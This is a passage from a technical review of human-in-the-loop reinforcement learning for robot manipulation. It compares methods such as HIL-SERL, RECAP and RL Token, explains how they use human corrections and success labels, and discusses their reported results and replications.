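The person takes over often at first. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Training on the memory card task took an hour and a half, including pauses and resets. The robot's 32,000 recorded steps amount to about 53 minutes of movement.

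### Two buffers and where each step goes

The program keeps two replay buffers. The demonstration buffer starts with the recorded demonstrations, and the RL buffer starts empty. Steps chosen by the policy go only into the RL buffer, while the person's corrections go into both. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer.

Suppose that the demonstration buffer holds 1,000 steps of demonstrations and 1,000 of corrections. The RL buffer holds the same 1,000 corrections and 19,000 steps chosen by the policy. With batches of 256 steps, the program uses each kind of step this often:

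| Kind of step | In the demonstration buffer? | In the RL buffer? | Average uses per 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Yes | No | 64 |
| Correction | Yes | Yes | 70 |
| Policy's own action | No | Yes | 6 |

A correction therefore has about 11 times as much influence on training as one of the policy's own steps. Without the second buffer, corrections would make up only 5% of the experience in this example.

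### Why the robot does not simply copy the correction

HIL-SERL uses an existing off-policy algorithm called RLPD, which makes two kinds of update. The first adjusts the value function towards

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a is the action that the robot carried out, whoever chose it, and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in the next state. The other update adjusts the policy to choose actions with high Q, with a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

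The value update uses the person's correction as the action a. The policy update has no term that rewards similarity to that action, so a correction can change the policy only by changing the estimated values.

For example, the card may be tilted against the slot, where pushing harder has an estimated value of 0.2. The person instead lifts the card and straightens it, which leaves the robot about 10 steps from success. With a reward of 1 and this task's discount factor of 0.97, lifting has a value of about 0.97¹⁰, or 0.74, so the policy learns to prefer it. If the robot later discovers a small twist that leads to success in 5 steps, that action has a value of 0.97⁵, or 0.86, and the policy switches to it, whereas a policy trained by imitation would keep lifting the card.

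Discounting also favours speed. HIL-SERL took 4.8 seconds on average to insert the card, and its imitation baseline took 8.3 seconds. At the start of the attempt, an insertion at 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23, and one at 8.3 seconds is worth only 0.08.

### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because these can inflate value estimates and make training unstable, especially early on. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the final reward, which raises the estimated value of both the robot's mistake and the person's rescue.

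Suppose the robot has jammed the card and, left alone, would free it and finish in 20 steps only one time in ten. The jammed state is then worth about 0.1 × 0.97²⁰, or 0.05. If a person always takes over and finishes in 20 steps, nearly every recorded jam leads to success. The value update uses the policy's next action instead of the person's, but the training data contain few examples of what follows that action, so the network may give it a similar value, close to 0.97²⁰, or 0.54. Training could then favour actions that jam the card.

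A shorter correction reduces this risk. If the person only frees the card and hands back control, the robot has to finish by itself, and any failures lower the estimate. Luo and colleagues made long takeovers early in training but shortened them as the policy improved.

Liu and colleagues compared estimated values with recorded returns during the flawed behavior that led up to a person taking over. HIL-SERL's estimates were too high on all five of their tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. The true error is probably larger, because the recorded returns include the effect of the person's help.

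Zhang and colleagues, who developed GAINS, also saw inflated values on real robots, and the robots often returned to bad states after repeated corrections. They name several other causes, including the many updates the program makes for each new piece of experience. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists poor value estimates among the main reasons a person has to take over, because they can make a robot keep moving away from its target.

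### Perfect scores on twelve policies

Luo and colleagues trained twelve policies and tested each in 100 attempts, all of which succeeded. The imitation baseline's success rate averaged 49.7%. Successful attempts took an average of 5.4 seconds with HIL-SERL and 9.6 seconds with imitation. The table shows eight of the twelve policies.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with imitation | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
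|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
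| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

All the policies except the one for the timing belt trained in 1 to 2.5 hours. For most tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger, with as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of human correction, so the comparison tests how each algorithm uses the person's help. For the Jenga and pan tasks, where intervening is hard, the baseline was behaviour cloning from 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively.

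A policy that succeeds 100 times in a row could still fail up to about 3% of the time. When the researchers ran three of the policies in sequence to assemble an IKEA shelf, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 10 attempts and imitation succeeded in one.

The policies also coped with some interference. The robot inserted the memory card while someone moved the motherboard, and it picked up objects again after someone forced its gripper open. Luo and colleagues attribute this to practice around the demonstrated path. During training on the memory card task, the positions the robot visited gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, whereas with HG-DAgger they were more scattered. Inside the funnel, small changes to an action greatly changed its estimated value, which clearly separated good movements from bad ones.

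These are impressive results for robots that learned from camera images in a few hours. But each policy learned one task in one laboratory set-up, and the researchers varied the starting conditions by only a few centimetres. They did not test the policies in cluttered or unfamiliar surroundings, and they are unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks.

### When corrections matter

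To find out how much the corrections contributed, Luo and colleagues removed them on three tasks and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of about 20. They also trained a version without any human help.

| Training | Memory card | Dashboard panel | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

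Flipping an object takes less than four seconds and is mostly one practised movement. Demonstrations show the robot roughly what to do, and it quickly finds out whether each attempt worked. The Jenga task is similar. Luo and colleagues gave no corrections there, and used 30 demonstrations and a person's judgement at the end of each attempt. The perfect score on that task is therefore evidence for the reinforcement learning algorithm, but not for learning from corrections.

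For the dashboard panel, the two arms have to grip the part, lift it, rotate it and line up several pins. If the robot got each of these four stages right 20% of the time, it would complete the whole task once in 625 attempts. Its training data contained 36,000 steps, enough for 180 attempts of the maximum length, so it might never earn a reward. If a person helped it through three of the stages, one attempt in five would succeed, giving the value function rewards to learn from.

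Corrections therefore matter most when the robot would rarely succeed alone and when it has to react to small errors during the task. The ablation does not show that corrections take less of a person's time than demonstrations. A person can record 200 ten-second demonstrations in just over half an hour, plus time for resets, while HIL-SERL needs someone to watch throughout training.

Three other methods also received 200 demonstrations, and none matched HIL-SERL on the memory card or the dashboard panel. DAPG, one of the three, penalises the policy for departing from the demonstrated actions. It succeeded in 8% of attempts on the memory card, 18% on the panel and 72% on the flip. Behaviour cloning, which only imitates the demonstrations, scored 12%, 35% and 46%, so DAPG beat it only on the flip.

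### What happened when others ran HIL-SERL

In 2026, several groups used HIL-SERL as a baseline for their own methods, and none reproduced the perfect scores across all their tasks. One comparison appears in *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), a study by Siemens and the Technical University of Munich.

| Study | Number of tasks | HIL-SERL's average success | HIL-SERL's lowest and highest | New method's average success |
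|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OHP-RL* | 3 | 50% | 16%, 98% | 79% |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 | 58% | 10%, 85% | 83% |
| *ReF-HIL* | 5 | 5% | 0%, 17% | 96% |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 5 | 56% | 0%, 100% | 97% |
| *UniIntervene++* | 5 | 84% | 75%, 90% | 90% |

*ReF-HIL* reports by far the worst scores for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL succeeded in 16.7% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into place, 1.7% of attempts to unscrew a cap and 6.7% of attempts to fit a gear. It never inserted a plug into a power strip or routed a two-branched cable. The researchers gave every method the same 20 demonstrations and adapted HIL-SERL's public code to their robot. They tested each final policy 60 times, but the reported spread does not include variation between training runs.

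This result may not reflect HIL-SERL's normal performance. It did worse than HG-DAgger on all five tasks, whereas in *OHP-RL* it did better than HG-DAgger on all three. It also failed completely with the power plug, although it inserted a USB connector in 90% of attempts in *UniIntervene++* and in every attempt in the original study. Differences in the adapted code, the training time or the operator's habits could have contributed. For example, an operator who tends to finish the task after each mistake would cause the inflated values that Luo and colleagues warn about.

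Short training times probably explain some of the failures reported by Iavorskaia and colleagues. They allowed 20 minutes for an easy peg insertion and 45 minutes for each other task, and trained each method three times with very similar results. HIL-SERL reached success rates of 100% and 94% on two peg tasks but never managed to route a cable round an obstacle and plug it in. Luo and colleagues had needed six hours of training for their timing belt task. Training time is a less convincing explanation for HIL-SERL's 10% success rate on an assembly task in Liu and colleagues' study, where it trained for more than two hours.

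In the best rerun, reported in *UniIntervene++*, people controlled the robot for 54% of the steps during HIL-SERL's training, and for 77% when it was learning to fold a towel. In the original study, the intervention rate fell to zero by the end of training.

The reruns support using HIL-SERL for short tasks with a clear sign of success, such as insertion. They give much less reason to expect near-perfect results on tasks with several stages, or within an hour. Every group was also comparing HIL-SERL with its own method, and had more reason to tune its own.

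### Learning from the action that the person rejected

HIL-SERL stores the person's action but doesn't use the fact that the person rejected the robot's action. *OHP-RL* describes this as HIL-SERL's main weakness. Its own method stores both actions and trains the policy towards the person's action and away from the robot's, while still learning from the task reward.

A learned weight sets the strength of this pull in each state. It tends towards 0 where the robot has acted alone. Where a person has taken over, its target is

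1 / (1 + e^(−D)),

where D is the estimated value of the person's action minus that of the policy's current choice. If the person's action is better by 0.4, the weight is 0.60. If the policy has improved and its own choice is now better by 0.4, the weight drops to 0.40. The person's influence therefore weakens without disappearing.

The new method's success rate was close to HIL-SERL's at pressing a bell (100% against 98%) but much higher at pushing a ball (70% against 36%) and moving a sandbag (68% against 16%). On the bell task, using a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced success to 76%, and removing the task reward reduced it to 34%, so the person's preferences could not replace the reward.

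The researchers also tested cruder corrections, in which the person moved the robot away from danger instead of towards the goal. Success with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%. For the algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, which partly imitates corrections, success fell from 66% to 30%.

### Taking credit away from the mistake

Liu and colleagues focus on the inflated values. Their method, PACT, first looks for the mistake. It trains a model on the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, then looks for a drop in that estimate shortly before a takeover.

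PACT then checks whether the value function rates the person's action above the policy's. Suppose that, at the moment of takeover, the policy's action has an estimated value of 0.6 and the person's has 0.5. The person evidently judged their own action to be better, so PACT subtracts the difference of 0.1 from the value target at the end of the flawed stretch. It subtracts less from earlier steps, down to 0.005 at the beginning, because they are less likely to have caused the takeover. If the value function already rates the person's action higher, PACT subtracts nothing. It also trains the policy directly to move towards the correction and away from the rejected action.

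PACT raised average success from 58% to 82.5% and reduced the intervention rate from 47% to 32%. In a 30-minute insertion test, it reached 90% success, compared with 60% without the value correction and 80% without the direct training of the policy.

PACT underestimated the recorded returns on all five tasks, and on four of them its error was larger than HIL-SERL's overestimate. The low estimates may not be a fault, since those returns include the person's rescue, but they show that PACT makes the values more cautious without making them precise. The progress model also assumes that demonstrations advance steadily, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may misjudge tasks with repeated or backward movements.

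### Setting a floor under good actions

*ReF-HIL* identifies a different weakness in existing methods, which is that they learn too little from the person's successes. A reward at the end of a long task takes many updates to reach the early steps, so the value function may underestimate good actions for most of a training session.

Their program trains a separate value function on demonstrations, takeovers that ended in success, and attempts that the person marked as unrecoverable. This function sets a minimum value for actions like the person's. Training penalizes the main value function for estimates below this minimum but lets them go above it. To avoid rewarding mistakes too, the program ranks the human-like action above up to ten of the robot's actions from before each takeover.

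They tested this on a recording of successful cable routing. After about five minutes of training, the value estimates differed from the actual returns by an average of 0.14 with the minimum and 0.65 without it. So even within one training run, value estimates can be too low for good early actions and too high for mistakes just before a rescue.

The method also sets a boundary around actions similar to the person's. Inside the boundary, the policy can choose whichever action has the highest estimated value. Outside it, the program lowers an action's value according to its distance from the human-like action, which draws the policy back. On cable routing, success fell from 95% to 46.7% without the minimum value and to about 77% without the boundary. On gear assembly, removing the boundary raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time taken, so staying close to a person's actions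 can also limit a robot's performance.

Encouraging the robot to copy human-like actions held it back even more. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the human-like action inside the fence, the robot succeeded in 45% of cable-routing attempts after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. They trained each version only once, but the result supports HIL-SERL's choice to evaluate corrections instead of imitating them.

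### Starting from a policy that already works

Iavorskaia and colleagues found a case where imitation helps. Res-HIL first trains a policy on 20 demonstrations and then freezes it. A second network learns a small adjustment to add to each of the frozen policy's actions. The adjustments start at zero, so the robot begins live training with the skill it gained from the demonstrations.

If the frozen policy moves the arm 5 millimetres to the right and the person moves it only 2 millimetres to the right, the second network learns an adjustment of −3 millimetres. Success earns a reward of 10, and the program subtracts up to 0.05 from the reward for each of the three steps before a takeover. On the easy peg task, Res-HIL reached a 100% success rate in 8 minutes. It reached 20% in 30 minutes when it didn't imitate the corrections, and 92% without the penalty.

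Imitation can speed up a robot's early learning but limit its final performance. Res-HIL learned faster than HIL-SERL, but HIL-SERL's successful attempts took less time on all three insertion tasks.

One of these tasks was to fit a lid into an opening, one edge first, to avoid damaging the parts. Res-HIL took 6 seconds and always followed the required order. HIL-SERL took 2 seconds but sometimes pushed the lid straight through. The researchers counted those attempts as failures, so it scored 84% instead of 100%. A reward for a fitted lid does not distinguish between the two methods. The demonstrations showed the right order, and Res-HIL stayed closer to them.

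### Hesitant corrections on a humanoid robot

Corrections are harder to use when the robot is difficult to control. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, studies a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. To take over, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has to match the robot's posture. Even skilled operators then hesitate or pull the hands back before making progress.

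The paper includes HIL-SERL among methods that typically assume ideal corrections. That criticism fits HG-DAgger better, since HIL-SERL can learn that a correction was poor. But HIL-SERL gives every human step the same extra weight in training, including hesitant ones.

ROVE divides each attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's period of adaptation and the recovery. The program subtracts 1 point for every step and 500 at the end of the adaptation period, so that neither the robot's mistake nor the operator's hesitation gets credit for the later success. When the researchers placed the 500-point penalty at the start of the takeover instead, success at erasing a whiteboard fell from 65% to 50% in otherwise identical tests.

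The value function also learns from videos of people doing the tasks and gives more weight to the better outcomes that followed similar situations. ROVE uses it to label the most promising 30% of the recorded movements as good and the rest as bad, then trains the policy on the movements with these labels attached. Over three rounds of collecting data and retraining, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied all the operator's actions, did worse than the policy it started from and often hesitated too.

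## RECAP: combining success labels with corrections

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses corrections and success labels to train a large robot model that folds laundry, builds boxes and makes espresso. Two smaller experiments, CEILing and ICoPro, had already tested whether corrections work better when combined with another signal.

### CEILing: a button for mistakes that nobody can correct

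HG-DAgger discards everything the robot does by itself, including its good movements. Keeping all of it means the training data include mistakes that the person did not manage to correct. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) gave the teacher a button for sorting the robot's own steps.

Their method, CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), starts with 10 demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task, and the program gives each step a weight q:

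- 1 as long as the teacher does nothing;
- 0 from the moment the teacher presses the button to mark the behaviour as bad, until the teacher presses it again;
- α while the teacher is correcting the robot, where α is the number of uncorrected steps in the replay buffer divided by the number of corrected ones.

The policy learns by imitation, with the loss −q log π(a | s), where q is the step's weight. A weight of 0 removes the step from training. If the buffer holds 900 uncorrected steps and 100 corrected ones, α is 9, so each correction counts nine times as much as an ordinary step. RECAP treats silence from the human as approval, whereas COACH learns nothing from it.

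Twelve people practiced with the controls for five minutes and then took part in a user study with a simulated robot arm. For each task, five of them trained the robot, using every method in turn. A training session lasted about 20 minutes.

| Method | What it learns from after the demonstrations | Close a microwave | Push a button | Lift a saucepan lid | Unplug a charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
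| Ratings only | The robot's approved steps | 81% | 41% | 42% | 32% |
| HG-DAgger | Corrections | 74% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) | Corrections and all the robot's own steps | 88% | 92% | 80% | 81% |
| CEILing | Corrections and the robot's approved steps | 92% | 94% | 91% | 90% |

Most of the improvement over HG-DAgger came from keeping the robot's own steps, which raised the average success rate from 73% to 85%. The button raised it to 92%. On each task, CEILing and IWR differed by no more than the typical variation between users.

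People marked only 1% to 7% of steps as bad, for example when the robot had pushed an object off the table or twisted its arm into a position they could not undo. Less skilled teachers used the button more and benefited more from it. On a real robot, CEILing reached success rates of 78% to 98% on four tasks, with at most 41 minutes of training for each.

CEILing only imitates, so it cannot learn which of several approved movements leads to the best result. It also learns nothing from the mistakes it discards.

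### ICoPro: imperfect corrections and an imperfect reward

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combined corrections with a reward function that describes the task only roughly. They expected the person and the reward to be wrong in different situations, so that each could compensate for the other. Their algorithm, ICoPro, repeats three phases:

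1. The agent acts, and a person looks at short clips of its behaviour. The person can replace one action in each clip, or none if all of them are good.
2. The program adjusts the agent's action values until the agent would choose the person's action in at least 98% of the corrected states.
3. The agent learns from the imperfect reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the program continues to enforce the corrections. In states that nobody has corrected, the program treats the choice of a slightly older version of the agent as if it were a correction. This keeps the policy from changing too quickly.

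When a person corrects the agent, the program requires the value of the person's action to exceed that of every other action by a margin of 0.05. If the person's action has a value of 0.50 and the agent's highest-valued action has 0.60, the loss is 0.60 + 0.05 − 0.50 = 0.15. The loss is zero once the person's action leads by at least 0.05.

Most of the experiments used simulated labellers, which corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the Atari game Boxing, with 2,000 corrections, the agent scored 62 points using both signals. It scored 2 with the reward alone and 25 with a version of HG-DAgger that used only the corrections. The labeller scored 66.

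The labellers for the Atari games were agents that had learned from the same simplified reward, but for longer. The Boxing labeller had trained for 10 million steps, and ICoPro for 500,000. These tests are therefore better evidence that corrections speed up learning than that they repair a misleading reward. ICoPro was also robust to careless labelling. Its performance held up when random actions replaced up to about a quarter of the corrections, and it did much better than the labellers when half were random.

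In a small test with human labellers, a policy learned to drive on a motorway from corrections and a reward that only penalised crashes. After 500 corrections, it crashed in 22% of test drives, compared with 41% for a policy that only imitated the same corrections, and it drove slightly faster. That crash rate is still high, but the policy clearly learned more from the reward and corrections together than from the corrections alone.

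### Turning a success label into a reward

RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", applies a similar combination to a much larger model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues introduced the method in *π*0.6* (2025) and presented a revised account at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems (2026).

The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and tasks, then from demonstrations of the task it has to master. After that, RECAP repeats this cycle:

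1. The robot attempts the task many times. An operator may watch some of the attempts and take over when the robot makes a mistake.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The program trains a value function on all the data for the task so far.
4. The program uses the value function to judge the recorded actions, and retrains the policy.

For laundry, the people who label an attempt check criteria such as the quality of the fold and where the garment lies. The program combines their answers into one label, then derives the reward from it:

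- every step before the end costs 1;
- a success at the end adds 0;
- a failure at the end costs a large fixed penalty.

Rewards are not discounted, so in a successful attempt the return from any moment is minus the number of steps remaining. The value function learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction, so its estimate reflects both the time to success and the risk of failure. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of finishing in 100 steps and a 10% chance of failing with a return of −1,000. The value is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −190, so the risk of failure lowers the value as much as 90 extra steps would.

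HIL-SERL updates each value estimate using its estimate for the next state. RECAP's value function instead learns from what happened in the rest of each recorded attempt. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this can give less accurate values than methods like HIL-SERL's, but they found it simple and very reliable.

### From values to positive and negative tags

COACH relies on a person to signal the advantage with button presses, while RECAP calculates it from the value function. The advantage of a stretch of behaviour is

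A = (rewards during the stretch) + V(state at the end) − V(state at the start).

Suppose that the value is −100 at the start of a ten-step stretch. The steps themselves cost 10.

| What the robot does in ten steps | Value at the end | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattens the shirt faster than usual | −85 | −10 − 85 + 100 | +5 |
| Flattens the shirt at the usual pace | −90 | −10 − 90 + 100 | 0 |
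| Crumples a finished fold | −130 | −10 − 130 + 100 | −40 |

In the first case, the robot has used 10 steps and come 15 steps closer to success, so it has gained 5 steps. When training on a particular task, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement.

This calculation can identify a mistake long before the attempt fails. Physical Intelligence's blog post about the method, *π*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot has trouble only later, when it tries to lock the portafilter into the machine. If the value function has learned that such a grip leads to trouble, the value drops as soon as the robot grips the handle, and the calculation marks the grip as the mistake.

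The program compares each action's advantage with a threshold for the task. Actions above the threshold get the tag "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's new data is positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, they raised it so that only about 10% was positive.

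The policy then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the tag as part of its input. When the robot works on its own, the program always supplies the positive tag. Suppose that the recordings contain 100 attempts to deal with a wrinkled shirt:

| Action in the wrinkled state | Positive tag | Negative tag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth first | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Fold at once | 12 | 48 | 60 |

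A policy that imitated the recordings without tags would smooth the shirt 40% of the time. A policy trained with tags smooths it in 28 cases out of 40, or 70%, when given the positive tag, and in 12 cases out of 60, or 20%, when given the negative tag. The policy learns from the bad examples what to do when given the negative tag, which the robot never receives in use.

In theory, a policy chosen this way performs at least as well as the mixture of behaviour in the recordings, if the advantages are correct. But the improvement is gradual. In the example, the robot still folds too early 30% of the time, which is one reason to repeat the cycle with new attempts.

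The program can also exaggerate the effect of the tag. It leaves the tag out of 30% of training examples, so the policy learns how to act without one as well. The sharpened probability of an action is proportional to

π(a | s) × (π(a | s, positive) / π(a | s))^β.

With β = 1, this is the ordinary policy with the positive tag. With β = 2, smoothing gets a weight of 0.4 × (0.7/0.4)² = 1.225 and folding gets 0.6 × (0.3/0.6)² = 0.15, so the robot smooths the shirt 89% of the time. High values of β can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold.

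They also tested two other ways of using the advantages, with the same recordings of T-shirts and shorts. The first gave more weight to actions with high advantages, much as Larchenko's program did when it chose video frames. The robot then succeeded reasonably often but was much slower. The second was a version of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. It was stable only when the researchers tightly limited how far the policy could change, and then it performed poorly. RECAP folded far more garments per hour than either.

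### Why corrections always get the positive tag

When an operator takes over, RECAP gives all of the operator's actions the positive tag instead of judging them with the value function. Like DAgger, it treats the person as an expert. The deployed robot imitates actions with positive tags, so it can use a recovery it would seldom have found by itself. The value function still tags the robot's own actions in the same attempt.

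Amin and colleagues admit that this rule has limits, because operators cannot guarantee the best possible behaviour and taking over from a moving robot is disruptive. In the 2025 version, they add that even experts give corrections of uneven quality and cannot improve subtle aspects of the robot's behaviour, such as its overall speed. The researchers therefore use corrections to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own practice for the details. In the 2026 version, they note that the value function could in principle tag corrections too, but they leave this for later work.

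The rule could do harm when operators are clumsy, as many were in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, because a hesitant recovery gets the same positive tag as the robot's best work. On a task where only the fastest tenth of the data is otherwise tagged positive, slow corrections could teach the robot to slow down.

Successful interventions could also make mistakes look less serious than they are, as with HIL-SERL. RECAP's attempts without an operator should reduce this problem, because they show what happens after a mistake when nobody intervenes.

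### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a robot with two arms and three cameras. They measured success rates and throughput (successful attempts per hour). The main comparison is with the same model after it had learned from demonstrations of the task but before it practised.

| Task | Time limit | Result after RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts from a basket | 200 seconds | Success was already close to the maximum, but throughput rose clearly |
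| Fold varied laundry (tested on a button-up shirt) | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | Throughput about doubled in the second round of training |

Success rates ended above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. If failures halved, most of the gain in throughput must have come from speed. Reducing failures from 20% to 10%, for example, would increase throughput by only an eighth if each attempt took as long as before. For espresso, however, Physical Intelligence says the success rate also more than doubled. That would mean failures fell from over half of all attempts to less than a tenth, a much larger change than the paper describes.

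For boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an operator could step in. Throughput fell after the first round and rose sharply after the second. The final policy folded about 90% of boxes and labelled about 90% within the time limit, but it still made mistakes when placing them on the stack. Most failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

The robot also improved without corrections. In an experiment with T-shirts and shorts, it practised alone for two rounds of 300 attempts. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and its throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds.

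In another experiment, the researchers targeted a single fault. They laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it incorrectly, and counted an attempt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Success labels alone can therefore remove a specific fault, at least when the robot sometimes gets the task right by itself and every attempt starts in much the same way.

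Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on only demonstrations and corrections to test whether practice was necessary. On T-shirts and shorts, it performed worse than the policy that also learned from the robot's own attempts. They say that the relative value of corrections and practice depends on the task, but that using both generally worked best. They do not report a test with practice but no corrections for boxes or espresso, so it is unclear how much the operators' corrections contributed to those results.

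The robot also worked for long periods outside these tests. It made espresso for 13 hours, folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home and assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. These runs demonstrate impressive endurance, but the measured improvements come from testing each policy in the setting where it had practised, so they do not show how well the skills would transfer elsewhere.

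### The work that people still do

RECAP still needs people to demonstrate each task, label the results, correct the robot and reset the scene between attempts. For the box task, one round requires 960 success labels. If each of the 360 supervised attempts lasted the full ten minutes, operators would spend 60 hours watching and correcting the robot.

Operators' corrections also help the robot find new solutions. RECAP has no special method of exploration, so it relies on these corrections and on random variation in the policy. The robot cannot learn a movement from success labels if neither it nor an operator has tried that movement.

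The method also learns in large, separate steps. After the robot collects a batch of attempts, the program retrains the policy and the value function, starting each time from their general-purpose versions so that errors do not build up from round to round. Each round of training takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on a high-end H100 chip. This is practical for a long task that the robot will repeat thousands of times, but cumbersome if the robot only needs to get better at inserting a plug.

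### RL Token: practising only the hardest part

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a faster method for such precise movements. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large model unchanged during practice and trains a much smaller policy to adjust its movements. The smaller policy takes over only for the critical part of a task, such as lining up a screwdriver with a screw.

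The small policy needs the information that the large model extracts from the camera images, but the model's full internal data are too large for it to learn from quickly. Before practice begins, the researchers train an extra network to compress these data into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". They test the compression by having another network reconstruct the original data from the token.

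During practice, the large model proposes the next ten movements, or a fifth of a second of action. The small policy receives this proposal and the RL token, and chooses its own movements a. It learns to minimise

−Q(s, a) + β‖a − ã‖²,

where ã is the proposal, Q is the estimated value, and β sets the penalty for departing from the proposal. To keep the small policy from simply copying, the program hides the proposal in half of the training examples.

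An operator ends each attempt by marking it a success or a failure, and a success earns a reward of 1. If the operator takes over, the program stores the operator's movements in place of the large model's proposal. The penalty then pulls the small policy towards the correction, but the policy can still choose another movement if the value function gives it a high enough value. A correction is therefore less binding than in RECAP, where it always gets the positive tag.

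Xu and colleagues tested the method on installing screws, fastening zip ties and plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables. Training for each task began with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, followed by 400 to 1,000 practice attempts. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast.

The Ethernet task needed only 15 minutes of robot data, although training took two hours in total because of resets and other delays. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) compares the number of steps needed to insert the cable, at 50 steps a second:

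| Who or what controlled the robot | Median number of steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 228 | 4.6 seconds |
| Expert operators | 146 | 2.9 seconds |
| Large model with the small policy | 66 | 1.3 seconds |

Half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than any of the operators' demonstrations. It had learned to press the connector against the socket and wiggle it, a technique nobody had shown it.

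In the same task, a version of DAgger that fine-tuned the large model on the operators' corrections succeeded about as often as the new method, but more slowly. HIL-SERL failed to learn the task. Xu and colleagues point out that their robot made 50 decisions a second instead of HIL-SERL's usual 10, and that they did not restrict it to a small area as the original system did. With single movements instead of groups of ten, the reward at the end also has to be passed back through many more decisions. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how HIL-SERL would perform in the conditions it was designed for.

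The new method reduces computing and practice time, but the operator also has to decide during training when the small policy should take over. The researchers can later use the operator's choices as examples to train the large model to make this decision itself.

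## Deciding when to ask a person for help

In most of the robot experiments described so far, a person watched throughout training and decided when to step in. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* calls this a "human bottleneck", because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how much training anyone can supervise.

Suppose a robot needs help six times an hour, and each time takes a person one minute, including the switch from other work. Someone who watches the robot continuously is occupied for 60 minutes to give 6 minutes of help. If robots reliably asked when they needed help, the same person could look after up to ten of them, but would have to divide their attention among the requests, so some robots would have to wait.

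Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on the supervisor as

burden = C × (L + I),

where C is the number of interventions, L is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and I is the average length of an intervention, all in time steps. If switching costs 10 steps, five interventions of 40 steps cost 250 steps, while fifty interventions of 4 steps cost 700. The person steers for 200 steps in both cases. The formula leaves out the time spent watching between interventions, which is often the largest cost when the person decides when to step in.

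### Three triggers on one attempt

Suppose a robot has ten seconds to insert a memory card. After two seconds, someone puts a red mug on the table, in view of the camera but out of the robot's way. After five seconds, the card catches on the edge of the slot. The robot has seen this view many times, and it keeps pushing.

| Trigger | When the mug appears | When the card jams | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
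| The person decides | No intervention | The person takes over about a second later, if they are still paying attention | Ten seconds of attention |
| The robot asks when it is unsure | An unnecessary request | No request, because the view is familiar | One wasted request and a failed attempt |
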